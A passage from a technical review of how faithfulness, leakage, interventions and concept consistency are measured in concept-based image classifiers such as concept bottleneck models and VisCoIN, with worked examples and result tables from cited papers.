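| AwA2 | No | 81.04 | 79.29 | 97.84 |
| AwA2 | Yes | 85.70 | 83.30 | 97.19 |
| CUB-200 | No | 63.05 | 61.49 | 97.52 |
| CUB-200 | Yes | 65.28 | 62.59 | 95.87 |

On both data sets, training with concept labels made the concepts better at predicting the species (higher "faithfulness") but slightly worse at matching the model they were supposed to explain (lower "fidelity"). Readers who want to know whether an explanation reflects what the model did should look at "fidelity", even though the other metric is called "faithfulness".

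The two definitions differ even more for a concept bottleneck model. Its predictions come directly from its concepts, so its agreement with itself is 100%, and Sarkar and colleagues therefore don't report "fidelity" for it. Its "faithfulness" on birds is 64.17%, which is its accuracy. That is higher than either FLAEM figure, although the paper states that FLAEM beats the earlier methods on all of its explainability metrics.

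### Do images with the same explanation get the same prediction?

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define faithfulness without training a mapping. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for an input and e(x) its explanation. Their measure of consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction:

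consistency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given e(x′) = e(x) ]

The score for the whole system is the average over inputs. "Consistency" here concerns predictions, not whether a concept looks the same across images.

Suppose a classifier explains its predictions for 100 photographs with either "red eye" or "no red eye".

| Explanation | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 36 | 4 |
| No red eye | 18 | 42 |

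A photograph explained by "red eye" has a consistency of 0.9 if the model predicted A and 0.1 if it predicted B. The average over all 100 photographs is

(36 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 + 18 × 0.3 + 42 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.676

Someone who always guessed the more common prediction for each explanation would be right 78 times out of 100. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for one yes-or-no concept and two classes, the main term of Yeh and colleagues' score has a simple formula, so nobody needs to train a mapping. The formula also gives 0.78 here.

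Sufficiency, the other measure that Dasgupta and colleagues propose, covers every input to which an explanation applies, even if the system explained that input differently:

sufficiency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given e(x) applies to x′ ]

If a model classifies a landscape as savannah because it contains a zebra, it should also classify any other landscape that contains a zebra as savannah, including one where its explanation was a baobab tree.

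Dasgupta and colleagues calculated both measures for Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule. The model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Anchors explained the prediction for one person with a loose rule. It gave the same rule as the explanation for 2,364 records in the test data, all with the same prediction, so consistency was 1.0. But the rule applied to 7,438 records, of which 7,049 had that prediction, so sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter rule raised sufficiency to 0.98 but applied to only 1,690 records.

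For a concept-based classifier, sufficiency can detect a fault that consistency misses. Suppose the "red eye" activation responds to dark foliage instead of red eyes. Every photograph explained by "red eye" might still be classified as species A, which gives perfect consistency. But if people judge which photographs show a red eye without relying on the activation, they will find red-eyed birds in bright grass that the model assigns to other species, and sufficiency falls.

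Neither measure can be estimated reliably from a sample in which explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues tested a trivial method that explained the classification of a film review by highlighting all of its words. This method has perfect consistency and sufficiency, because reviews with exactly the same words get the same prediction. But no two reviews in the sample had the same explanation, so there was nothing to compare and the estimator returned 0 for both measures.

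A list of 256 activations with several decimal places has the same problem. Grouping similar explanations helps, but the result then depends on the grouping. SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from its inputs, has perfect consistency in theory because those contributions must add up to the output. On the census data, its estimated consistency was 0.02 with the original values, 0.11 after fine rounding, 0.95 after coarser rounding, and 0.68 when the researchers kept only the signs.

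The ranking of explanation methods can also depend on the test data. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). The results of an evaluation on a balanced set of birds may therefore not hold for a forest where one species is common.

### Rebuilding the prediction with no extra learning

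Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness by the error of a surrogate, a function that tries to reproduce the model's output from the explanation alone. They argue that the surrogate stands for the mental calculation a person has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation requires a trained network, the explanation has only moved the difficulty from the model to the surrogate.

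They require that the surrogate be as simple as possible, that it use every part of the explanation, and that the error cover all classes. Yeh and colleagues' measure meets none of these requirements, because it adds a trained network, ignores the importance values that the user sees, and checks only whether the top class is correct. The measure for ICE, a method that finds concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, needs no trained network, but it still rebuilds the hidden features first. It also ignores the importance values, so replacing them with random numbers would not change the score.

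Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, copies the form of a classifier's last layer. The explanation for class i consists of K concepts, each with an activation pₖ and an importance αₖ. The surrogate's score is

ŷᵢ = Σ_k αₖ · pₖ

The surrogate has no parameters to learn. SURF measures two errors. The first is the average absolute difference between the model's class scores and the surrogate's. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences after both sets of scores are converted into probabilities, which is the share of probability that the surrogate distributes across classes differently from the model.

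The toy classifier gave A and B scores of 1.7 and 0. If the explanation mentioned only the red eye, the surrogate would give them 2.0 and −1.0. The average score error would be (0.3 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.65. The probability of A would be 0.95 instead of 0.85, so the probability error would be about 0.11. Both sets of scores predict A, so comparing only the predicted classes would show no error.

Kumar and Ahuja measure the error in both class scores and probabilities because each measure has a weakness. Class scores have no fixed scale, and averaging their errors over many classes can hide a mistake on the predicted class. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the predicted class often has most of the probability, so large mistakes in the other classes' scores may barely change the error.

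### Seven methods, measured over all classes

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods for finding concepts in trained networks. The main test used a ResNet-50 that classified Caltech-101 photographs, with five concepts per class. C-SHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method. MCD represents a concept by several directions in the feature space instead of one, and HU-MCD is a version that finds concepts in segmented images. The last row is for a sparse autoencoder with 505 concepts shared across the 101 classes.

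| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Predictions rebuilt from ICE's explanations match the model's top class on 98.9% of images, but on average they assign 63% of the probability to different classes than the model does. For example, the model might give a class a probability of 0.90 while the surrogate gives it 0.27, which is still more than it gives any other class. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods, including the autoencoder, is faithful.

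They suggest two causes. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "face" therefore work badly on a photograph of a chair, but the error includes the "face" score for both kinds of image. Second, most of the methods don't require the concepts to account for the full class score. MCD accounts for it exactly, but only by including a remainder that has no interpretation. Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero because a user could not see it in the explanation.

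The ranking also depends on what the importance values mean. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which can't represent evidence against a class, and its designers didn't intend them as weights in a sum. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja took the importances from the classifier's own weights, which suits their surrogate much better. Part of the gap between CRAFT and MCD may therefore come from the importance values rather than the concepts. Still, a user who sees only concepts and importances has little choice but to combine them in some simple way.

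The results on other tasks are similarly poor but rank the methods less clearly:

- In predicting facial attributes, only ICE, MCD and the autoencoder did much better than chance, and MCD came closest to the model's scores.
- In estimating age from a photograph, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average. The model itself was wrong by 5.14 years on average, so the surrogate's error was large by comparison.
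- On VGG11, an older image classifier, the autoencoder had the lowest score error and probability error but matched the model's top class on only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

The VGG11 result shows that measuring errors over all classes involves a trade-off. It suits someone who wants to know how the model scored the alternatives, but someone who only wants to know why the model predicted one species might reasonably prefer the explanation that leads to that species more often.

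Kumar and Ahuja repeated the Caltech-101 test with increasing numbers of concepts, and only MCD and HU-MCD improved consistently before levelling off. They suggest using the number of concepts at which the error stops falling, whereas most earlier work picked the number arbitrarily.

### Which parts apply to built-in concepts

All seven methods explain already trained classifiers, and Kumar and Ahuja explicitly distinguish these methods from concept bottleneck models. Their results are therefore not evidence that VisCoIN or FaCT is unfaithful. The surrogate would have zero error if it were given all of VisCoIN's activations and the weights of VisCoIN's linear head, whatever the concepts meant.

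The argument for rebuilding the prediction does apply when an explanation shows fewer concepts than the model uses. VisCoIN predicts from 256 concepts, and an explanation might show eight. An evaluator should then rebuild the class scores from those eight and report the error. Relevance values are relative to the strongest concept, so a user would also need the size of that concept's contribution to recover the score.

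FLINT and FLAEM are closer to the models in the benchmark, since one part of the system makes the prediction and another explains it. FLAEM maps concepts to classes with a single linear layer, so it already has the simple form that Kumar and Ahuja want. However, Sarkar and colleagues' agreement figures cover only the top class, and ICE's results show how much error such figures can miss. Comparing the two parts' class probabilities would take little extra work.

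FaCT is harder to fit into this scheme because its weights change with the image. A user can check the sum for one photograph but can't use the same weights to work out the prediction for the next. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate covers only the last linear layer, and they leave earlier layers to future work. One could still measure how well a fixed table of average weights reproduces FaCT's scores, which would show how far its explanations generalise across images.

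A linear surrogate can also be too strict a test of faithfulness. The concept bottleneck model for knee x-rays has a three-layer head, which may combine clinical signs in ways that no weighted sum can express. A large surrogate error would then show that a list of concepts and weights does not adequately explain the model, but the model might still base every prediction on those concepts.

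## Leakage and interventions: whether a concept carries only what its name says

A linear head can account for every class score exactly and still mislead, because a concept's activation may carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose species A and B both have red eyes, and the extractor gives "red eye" an activation of 0.9 for photographs of A, 0.7 for photographs of B, and less than 0.5 for birds without red eyes. With a threshold of 0.5, the extractor identifies red eyes correctly every time, but the activation also distinguishes A from B.

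Suppose the head gives A a score of 50 times the activation minus 40, and always gives B a score of 0. A's score is 5 for a photograph of A and −5 for a photograph of B, so the model separates the species almost perfectly. Its explanation for choosing A is the red eye, but B has red eyes too. The model separated them by the difference between activations of 0.9 and 0.7. Information like this, which a concept's activation carries but its name doesn't convey, is called leakage.

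### One concept that does the work of ten

Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with the knee x-rays. They trained concept bottleneck models, each with only one of the ten clinical concepts, and compared each model with a head that received the true value of that concept. If an activation carries only its concept, it should predict the arthritis grade about as well as the true value does. The table gives the root mean square error in the grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

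| Input to the head | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, even the worst single concept activation predicted the grade better than the best single true concept value. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value but 0.44 with the jointly trained activation, almost as low as with all ten activations. Although that activation was named after one clinical sign, it carried most of the model's information about the grade.

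Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only way to get a bottleneck model that works as intended. The sequential results are less clear-cut, because the extractor never receives the grade in sequential training, yet for nine of the ten concepts its activations predicted the grade better than the true values did, by 0.02 to 0.09. This is possibly because the activations are continuous. If the true value must be a whole number, an estimate of 1.4 may indicate a worse knee than an estimate of 1.1, even though both round to 1.

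*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with showing that continuous scores, such as probabilities, let a head exploit information about other concepts or about the class. But the x-ray result could also have an explanation other than leakage. Most of the concept labels come from a single radiologist, so a network trained on thousands of them might estimate a sign more accurately than its label does. Comparing the network's estimates with the labels would then make better measurement look like leakage.

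### Measuring leakage in bits

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) uses two measures of leakage from earlier work. Both depend on mutual information, I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Entropy, H(b), measures this uncertainty. A label that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit.

Let y be the class, cᵢ the true value of concept i, and ĉᵢ its activation. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that the activation has about the class, as a share of the uncertainty about the class:

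CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two activations have about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)))

Subtracting the true values' information matters because concepts are supposed to help predict the class, and some concepts naturally occur together.

Take two equally common species and a yes-or-no concept that matches the species label with probability p, whichever species it is. The concept's information about the species is

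I = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If the true concept matches the label 75% of the time, it carries 0.19 bits of information about the label. If the predicted concept matches the label 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits. The label's entropy is 1 bit, so the concept-task leakage is (0.53 − 0.19) / 1 = 0.34. Now suppose eye colour and wing colour are unrelated in the true labels, but their predictions agree 90% of the time and each is "yes" half the time. The inter-concept leakage is then 0.53.

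These measures compare amounts of information, so they can miss a concept that carries the wrong information. Suppose the "red eye" activation responds to dark foliage, and both foliage and red eyes match the species label 75% of the time. The activation and the true concept each carry 0.19 bits about the label, so concept-task leakage is zero. If foliage and eye colour are otherwise unrelated, the activation agrees with the true concept on only 62.5% of photographs. An evaluator therefore has to report concept accuracy as well as leakage.

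### Concept detection and leakage in news articles

Moreau and colleagues studied how concept accuracy relates to leakage using N24News, a collection of news articles paired with images. They kept four categories (sports, music, food and technology) and used a language model to generate 195 concepts. They labelled the articles with these concepts using models rather than by hand. CLIP scored how well each concept fitted an article's image, another model scored how well it fitted the text, and the sum served as the concept's true value for that article.

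They trained a jointly optimised bottleneck model on these values and sorted its concepts by prediction error. The model classified 98.1% of articles correctly, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. Poorly predicted concepts leaked significantly more information about the category than the others. Concepts with more task leakage also tended to have more inter-concept leakage. This is partly expected, because two activations that both carry extra information about the category will usually share some of it.

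One of their concepts, "athletic performance", illustrates such leakage. Early in training, it was most active for sports articles, as expected. But its typical activation also differed clearly between food, music and technology articles, although there is no reason for food articles to involve more athletics than technology articles do. Later in training, the activations for these three categories became nearly the same.

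That improvement came from f-CBM, a model that penalizes concept-task leakage during joint training. It also replaces each weight in the head with a learnt curve, so a concept's contribution can level off at high activations. The contributions still add up to the class score. The table compares f-CBM with three other bottleneck models on the same articles.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Concept error | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
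|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 97.3 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Label-free | 98.1 | 1.806 | 0.388 | 0.130 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3 | 0.296 | 0.377 | 0.136 |
| f-CBM | 97.7 | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The two most accurate models leak the most, but accuracy differs by at most one point. Label-free's high concept error is partly an artefact of its training objective, which compares the pattern of activations with the labels but ignores the scale of the activations.

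f-CBM's low task leakage is weak evidence that its concepts are clean, since its training penalises almost the same quantity. The ablations show that the design of the head matters too. Replacing the linear head with curves halved the concept error from 0.220 to 0.107 and reduced task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. A head that is too simple for the task seems to put pressure on the concepts to carry additional information.

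Moreau and colleagues claim that f-CBM leaks less than every competitor across all data sets and backbones, but their figures include an exception. On 15 bird species with the larger backbone, f-CBM had a task leakage of 0.045, compared with 0.025 for independent training. f-CBM was also 13 points more accurate, at 85.3%.

### Is the concept right, and does it come from the right place?

Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3% of attributes wrong. This error rate may be less impressive than it sounds, because most attributes are absent from most birds. If a concept appears in one photograph in ten, a model that never predicts it is still right 90% of the time. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of predicted concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the model predicts. Koh and colleagues give an F1 score of 0.92 for the bottleneck models and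 0.77 for linear probes on the black box.

Even a concept with a high F1 score may rely on the wrong part of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga, Raman and colleagues (2025) showed that continuous concept scores may depend on parts of the image outside the concept's location. With annotated bird parts, one could test this by covering the wing and the tail in turn. The "wing colour" activation should change when the wing is covered but stay nearly constant when the tail is. Unlike a saliency map, this test measures the model's response directly, although a covered wing is an unusual input for the model.

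Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of their bird photographs. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new scenes, with one kind of scene for each species. In the test images they shuffled the scenes, so a species that had always appeared in a forest might now appear in a coffee shop. The black-box classifier got the species wrong in 62.7% of test images, while the three bottleneck models got it wrong in 48 to 50%.

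The bottleneck models did better, perhaps because many species share each concept, so no single background is associated with it. But they got about 7% of the concepts wrong, twice as many as on ordinary photographs. Since a bird's wing colour doesn't depend on the scenery, this suggests that some activations relied on the background. Part of the increase may have come from the pasting itself.

### Correcting concepts by hand

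Another test is an intervention, which replaces a predicted concept with its true value to see whether the final prediction improves. Interventions also have a practical use, since a radiologist who notices that a model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur could correct that concept and get a new grade. An evaluator can simulate these corrections by using the concept labels to replace one concept, then two, and so on, and plot accuracy against the number replaced.

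For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, but a slightly higher error when none were, which makes sense because its head had been trained only on true values.

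They also trained a joint model with very little weight on the concept labels, and giving it the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse. The same thing happens in the example with two red-eyed species. If someone sees a photograph of species B and correctly changes the "red eye" activation from 0.7 to 1, A's score rises from −5 to 10 and the model's prediction changes from B to A, which is wrong.

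A falling curve therefore suggests that the head depends on information that the correction erased. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the head may not use the concepts, the replaced concepts may already have been right, or the true values may be on a different scale from the activations. In Moreau and colleagues' test on news articles, CT-CBM's accuracy fell as they corrected more concepts, and Label-free's barely changed. Accuracy with independent training rose at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Only f-CBM's accuracy rose consistently, which supports its low leakage score with a test that its training did not directly target.

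The effect of an intervention also depends on how the concept values are replaced. The jointly and sequentially trained bird models pass unbounded scores to the head instead of probabilities, so "present" has no obvious numerical value. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each score in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They also corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the part was visible in the photograph.

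A rising intervention curve gives little information about the extractor. Once every concept is set to its true value, a bottleneck model no longer uses the image, so accuracy at the end of the curve depends only on the head. An independently trained head would do well there even if its extractor responded to dark foliage instead of red eyes. The intervention test therefore shows whether the head uses the concepts sensibly, but concept accuracy is needed to check the extractor.

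### Wrong concepts behind a perfect classifier

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) argues that leakage and wrong concepts are separate failures. Post-hoc bottleneck models keep a trained network fixed and learn only a map from its features to concepts, followed by a head. The paper calls the map faithful if it has the lowest possible average concept error on images from the task, regardless of how the head uses the concepts.

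The main experiment uses synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. Because the true concepts are known, Schmalwasser and colleagues could put two heads on the same concepts. One was an ordinary trained head, and the other was a fixed rule that maps the true shape, colour and texture to the right class and cannot adapt to faulty concepts. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

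| Source of the concept training | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| True labels, visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
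| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained head is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts, much as random concepts can support accurate predictions. The differences between the concepts show up in the fixed rule's accuracy, which falls to 21% with concepts learnt from visually different images. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, it is barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

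Average concept accuracy is also a poor guide. It is 85% for the Grounding DINO concepts, which are almost useless to the fixed rule, and 70% for concepts that work almost perfectly. Grounding DINO had trouble detecting many of these concepts, and a map that seldom marks a concept as present can still have high average accuracy when most concepts are absent. In the 70% case, the activations may have ranked the images correctly but been cut off at the wrong threshold.

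Random labelling errors did little damage because they largely cancel out in training, but systematic errors do not. If a labelling model outputs "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept map learns to respond to water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring how strongly labelling errors correlate with the network's features. Grounding DINO scored best of the three labelling models on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.142, but its concepts did worst with the fixed rule. The measure can detect a systematic error, but this result gives little reason to use it to choose between labelling models.

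The paper's example of correct concepts with a head that exploits leakage is the model trained on true labels and task images. It has no concept error, but its trained head scores 0.56 on NICC, a published leakage measure. The example of the opposite case, wrong concepts without leakage, is less convincing because NICC is zero by definition with the fixed rule, even when the concepts are wrong about half the time. This shows that concept error and leakage are logically distinct, but not how often wrong concepts occur without leakage in practice.

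A more serious objection is that the definition of faithfulness requires a concept's activations to be correct, but not to be caused by the feature the concept names. If all red-eyed birds in the task images, and only those birds, appeared in front of dark foliage, a red-eye activation that responded only to the foliage would have no concept error and would count as faithful. The error would show up only in images without this correlation, such as one of a red-eyed bird on a beach.

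### The case for letting some information leak

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that banning leakage makes models impractical, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete. No list of 22 attributes can distinguish every pair of 200 bird species, so a model that predicts from those attributes alone will make mistakes it could have avoided by using the photograph directly.

He therefore defines benign leakage by two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires that the concept representations include whatever else in the image helps to predict the class. If r stands for this additional part, x for the image and c for the true concepts, then

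I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

where the bar means "once c is known". The second condition, localisation, requires that the useful information about a concept sit in the component that an intervention changes. The rest can then stay in place when a user corrects the concept.

To encourage this, the training objective includes an intervention loss, which penalises the model for predicting the wrong class even when all the labelled concepts are set to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga tested it on the bird data by comparing a hybrid model, with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled activations, to an independently trained model restricted to the 22 concepts.

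| | Hybrid with intervention loss | Independent training |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy (%) | 73.31 | 47.61 |
| Concept ROC-AUC (%) | 93.65 | 93.90 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a photograph with the concept gets a higher activation than one without it. The hybrid model predicted the concepts about as well, was 25.7 points more accurate at identifying species, and improved further when the concepts were corrected. Large hybrid models trained without the intervention loss hardly responded to corrections.

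Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the models' five largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average, compared with 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starts. A hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as a model without leakage does, and asks why anyone should call it less interpretable.

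The top weights don't show how much of a score comes from everything else, and five hundred small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's 25.7-point advantage must come mainly from unnamed activations, since its concepts are no better. A user who sees only the 22 concepts therefore misses much of what determined the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept set can't fully explain any model's predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's output. If a model uses only twenty-two attributes, they can completely account for its output, including its mistakes, even though they can't explain why a bird belongs to its species. This is an advantage of the less accurate model for someone who needs to know why it answered as it did. Someone who mainly wants the right species and the ability to make corrections has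 good reason to prefer the hybrid.

Openly declared extra activations are also less misleading than the leakage in the red-eye example. An evaluator can add up the unnamed activations' contributions and report their share of the score, but can't do the same for the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, because it appears in the explanation as part of the red eye.

### What if the user corrects only some concepts?

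The intervention loss trains the model for the case where every concept is correct. In practice, a radiologist might check only two or three concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper partly revises his own proposal.

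It defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the change in average task loss:

harm(S) = loss after correcting S − loss before any correction

A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse. For example, a model might grade a knee by adding an activation for bone spurs to an unnamed activation. It misses a spur and sets "bone spur" to 0 instead of 1, but it has learnt to set the unnamed activation to 1 in such cases, so the total is right. If a radiologist then corrects "bone spur" to 1, the total becomes 2, which is too high.

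Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The proof uses squared error, which has no upper limit, but sufficiency is measured by mutual information, which doesn't depend on the size of a mistake. A rare but enormous error can therefore have almost no effect on sufficiency and a large effect on the loss. This refutes the claim that the two conditions guarantee safe corrections, but it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers suffer much harm.

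The researchers ran experiments on the bird data with 80 sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they trained hybrid models and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They also tried a second training term, the monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that increases the task loss.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Worst harm along the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
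|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Intervention and monotonic losses | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the task loss by 0.0198 on average. The intervention loss removed that increase, but in 91.2% of correction orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the worst harm by more than 90%. Species accuracy stayed close to 78% in all three versions. Corrections also did more harm when the 50 concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is when a model most needs extra information.

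The average harm was small, despite the 91.2% figure. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises even slightly at any stage, and the average worst rise was only 0.0054. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, that probability typically fell by about half a per cent of its value. The harm to a few photographs could still be larger.

Random orders also include combinations of corrections that no expert would choose. Correcting a wing's colour but not the closely related colour of the back may produce concept values that never occur together, a problem deletion tests also have. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing realistic correction policies. For a medical model, that would mean recording which signs radiologists check and measuring the harm to individual patients.

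### Concepts that have no labels

All these tests need a true value for each concept, either to subtract in the leakage formulas or to insert in an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment with an ordinary network used concept labels even though the network had no concept loss, because the intervention loss inserted their values during training.

Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a partial way round this for concepts trained on one set of labelled images and used on another. They train a classifier to distinguish the two sets using the network's features. If its error rate is ε, their measure of the difference between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On the synthetic images, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with how much the concepts deteriorated on the new set. It requires concept labels for the original images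 but not for the new ones.

VisCoIN, FLINT and FaCT can discover concepts without labels. One could still calculate how much information two of their activations share, but there would be no natural baseline for comparison. Two activations may share information because of leakage, or because the concepts they represent often occur together, as red eyes and black feathers do on birds.

Probing for known properties reveals only a little about what a network has learnt. Koh and colleagues tried to recover the ten clinical signs from a self-explaining neural network trained on the x-rays. The average error was 0.68, the same as for the black box and higher than the bottleneck models' 0.53 to 0.54. So the network had not learnt the radiologists' signs in an easily readable form, but it may have learnt other, equally coherent signs that the probes could not detect.

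Testing a concept after somebody has named it is more useful. The researchers who named a VisCoIN concept "Red-eye" could label a few hundred new photographs by whether the bird has red eyes, then check how well the activation separates the two groups. Next, they could check whether the strength of the activation still predicts the species among only the red-eyed birds. If it does, the activation carries something that the name leaves out, perhaps a shade of red, which a better name could include, or the dark foliage behind the bird.

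## Consistency: whether one concept means the same thing each time

The name "Red-eye" is useful only if the concept responds to red eyes from one photograph to the next. Researchers call this consistency, but they also use the word for several other properties. Their measures differ in what changes between observations and what should stay the same.

| What changes | What should stay the same | Example of a test |
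|---|---|---|
| The photograph | The property that activates the concept | Compare the image regions behind the activation |
| The photograph in which someone turns the concept up | The visible effect | Train a classifier to recognise the effect |
| An irrelevant detail, or nothing at all | The explanation | Add a date stamp, or run the method twice |
| The training run | The set of concepts | Match the concepts from two runs |

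A model can do well on one row and badly on another. A concept that reliably detects red eyes may disappear after retraining. Another that responds to unrelated things can still produce the same output every time for the same photograph. Dasgupta and colleagues' consistency is different because it concerns predictions.

### Turning a concept up in 100 images

If turning up a VisCoIN concept reddens the eye of one generated bird and lengthens the beak of another, no single name will fit. Parekh and colleagues therefore test whether a simple classifier can learn to recognise each concept's effect. For one concept, the test has five steps:

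1. Find the classes for which the concept is most relevant, and take the 100 training photographs from them that activate it most. Let m be its highest activation among these.
2. Generate two images from each photograph, one with the concept's activation set to 2m and one with it set to zero. All other activations keep their values.
3. Pass the 200 images through the black-box ResNet50 as far as the second of its four blocks, and pool the features over the whole image, so that each image becomes a list of 512 numbers.
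4. Train a linear classifier to separate the "high" images from the "zero" images.
5. Generate another 200 images in the same way from test photographs, and record the share that the classifier gets right.

If the classifier recognises 90 of the 100 high images and 80 of the 100 zero images, the concept scores 170/200, or 85%. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the average and standard deviation across all concepts, first at twice the maximum activation and then at three times.

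| Data set | Activation | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 2m | 72.6 ± 18.0 | 55.6 ± 13.6 | 85.0 ± 8.4 |
| | 3m | 76.4 ± 20.8 | 56.7 ± 14.1 | 93.4 ± 6.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 2m | 70.0 ± 16.3 | 54.9 ± 13.3 | 82.7 ± 8.3 |
| | 3m | 77.3 ± 19.6 | 55.2 ± 13.5 | 91.6 ± 6.3 |
| CelebA-HQ | 2m | 82.6 ± 22.7 | 57.0 ± 17.3 | 85.5 ± 13.9 |
| | 3m | 83.4 ± 22.9 | 59.5 ± 19.2 | 90.9 ± 13.8 |

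VisCoIN has the highest average in every row. On birds, its lead over FLINT at 2m is 12.4 points, or about ten standard errors, treating the 256 concepts in each system as independent. On faces, with only 64 concepts, the lead is 2.9 points, which is smaller than its standard error of 3.3. VisCoIN's concepts also vary less than FLINT's, so a user is less likely to find one with an unpredictable effect.

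### Strong changes score better than weak ones

Parekh and colleagues conclude from the higher scores at 3m that emphasising a concept makes the visual changes stronger and more consistent. Greater strength would be enough to explain the rise, though. Suppose a concept adds exactly the same amount of redness to every image, and that redness otherwise varies between images along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the concept adds d, the best rule is to call an image "high" when its redness exceeds d/2, and the share of correct answers is

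accuracy = F(d/2)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. An added redness of 2 gives 84.1%, and an added redness of 3 gives 93.3%. VisCoIN's scores on birds were 85.0% and 93.4%. So close a match is partly luck, since the real test uses 512 features and averages over many concepts, but it shows that the score can rise this much while the concept's consistency stays the same.

By the same formula, a concept that adds a redness of only 0.2 to every image would score 54%, even though its effect is uniform. FLAEM's 55.6% on birds might therefore mean that its concepts have inconsistent effects, or that its decoder, which has only three layers, barely shows them.

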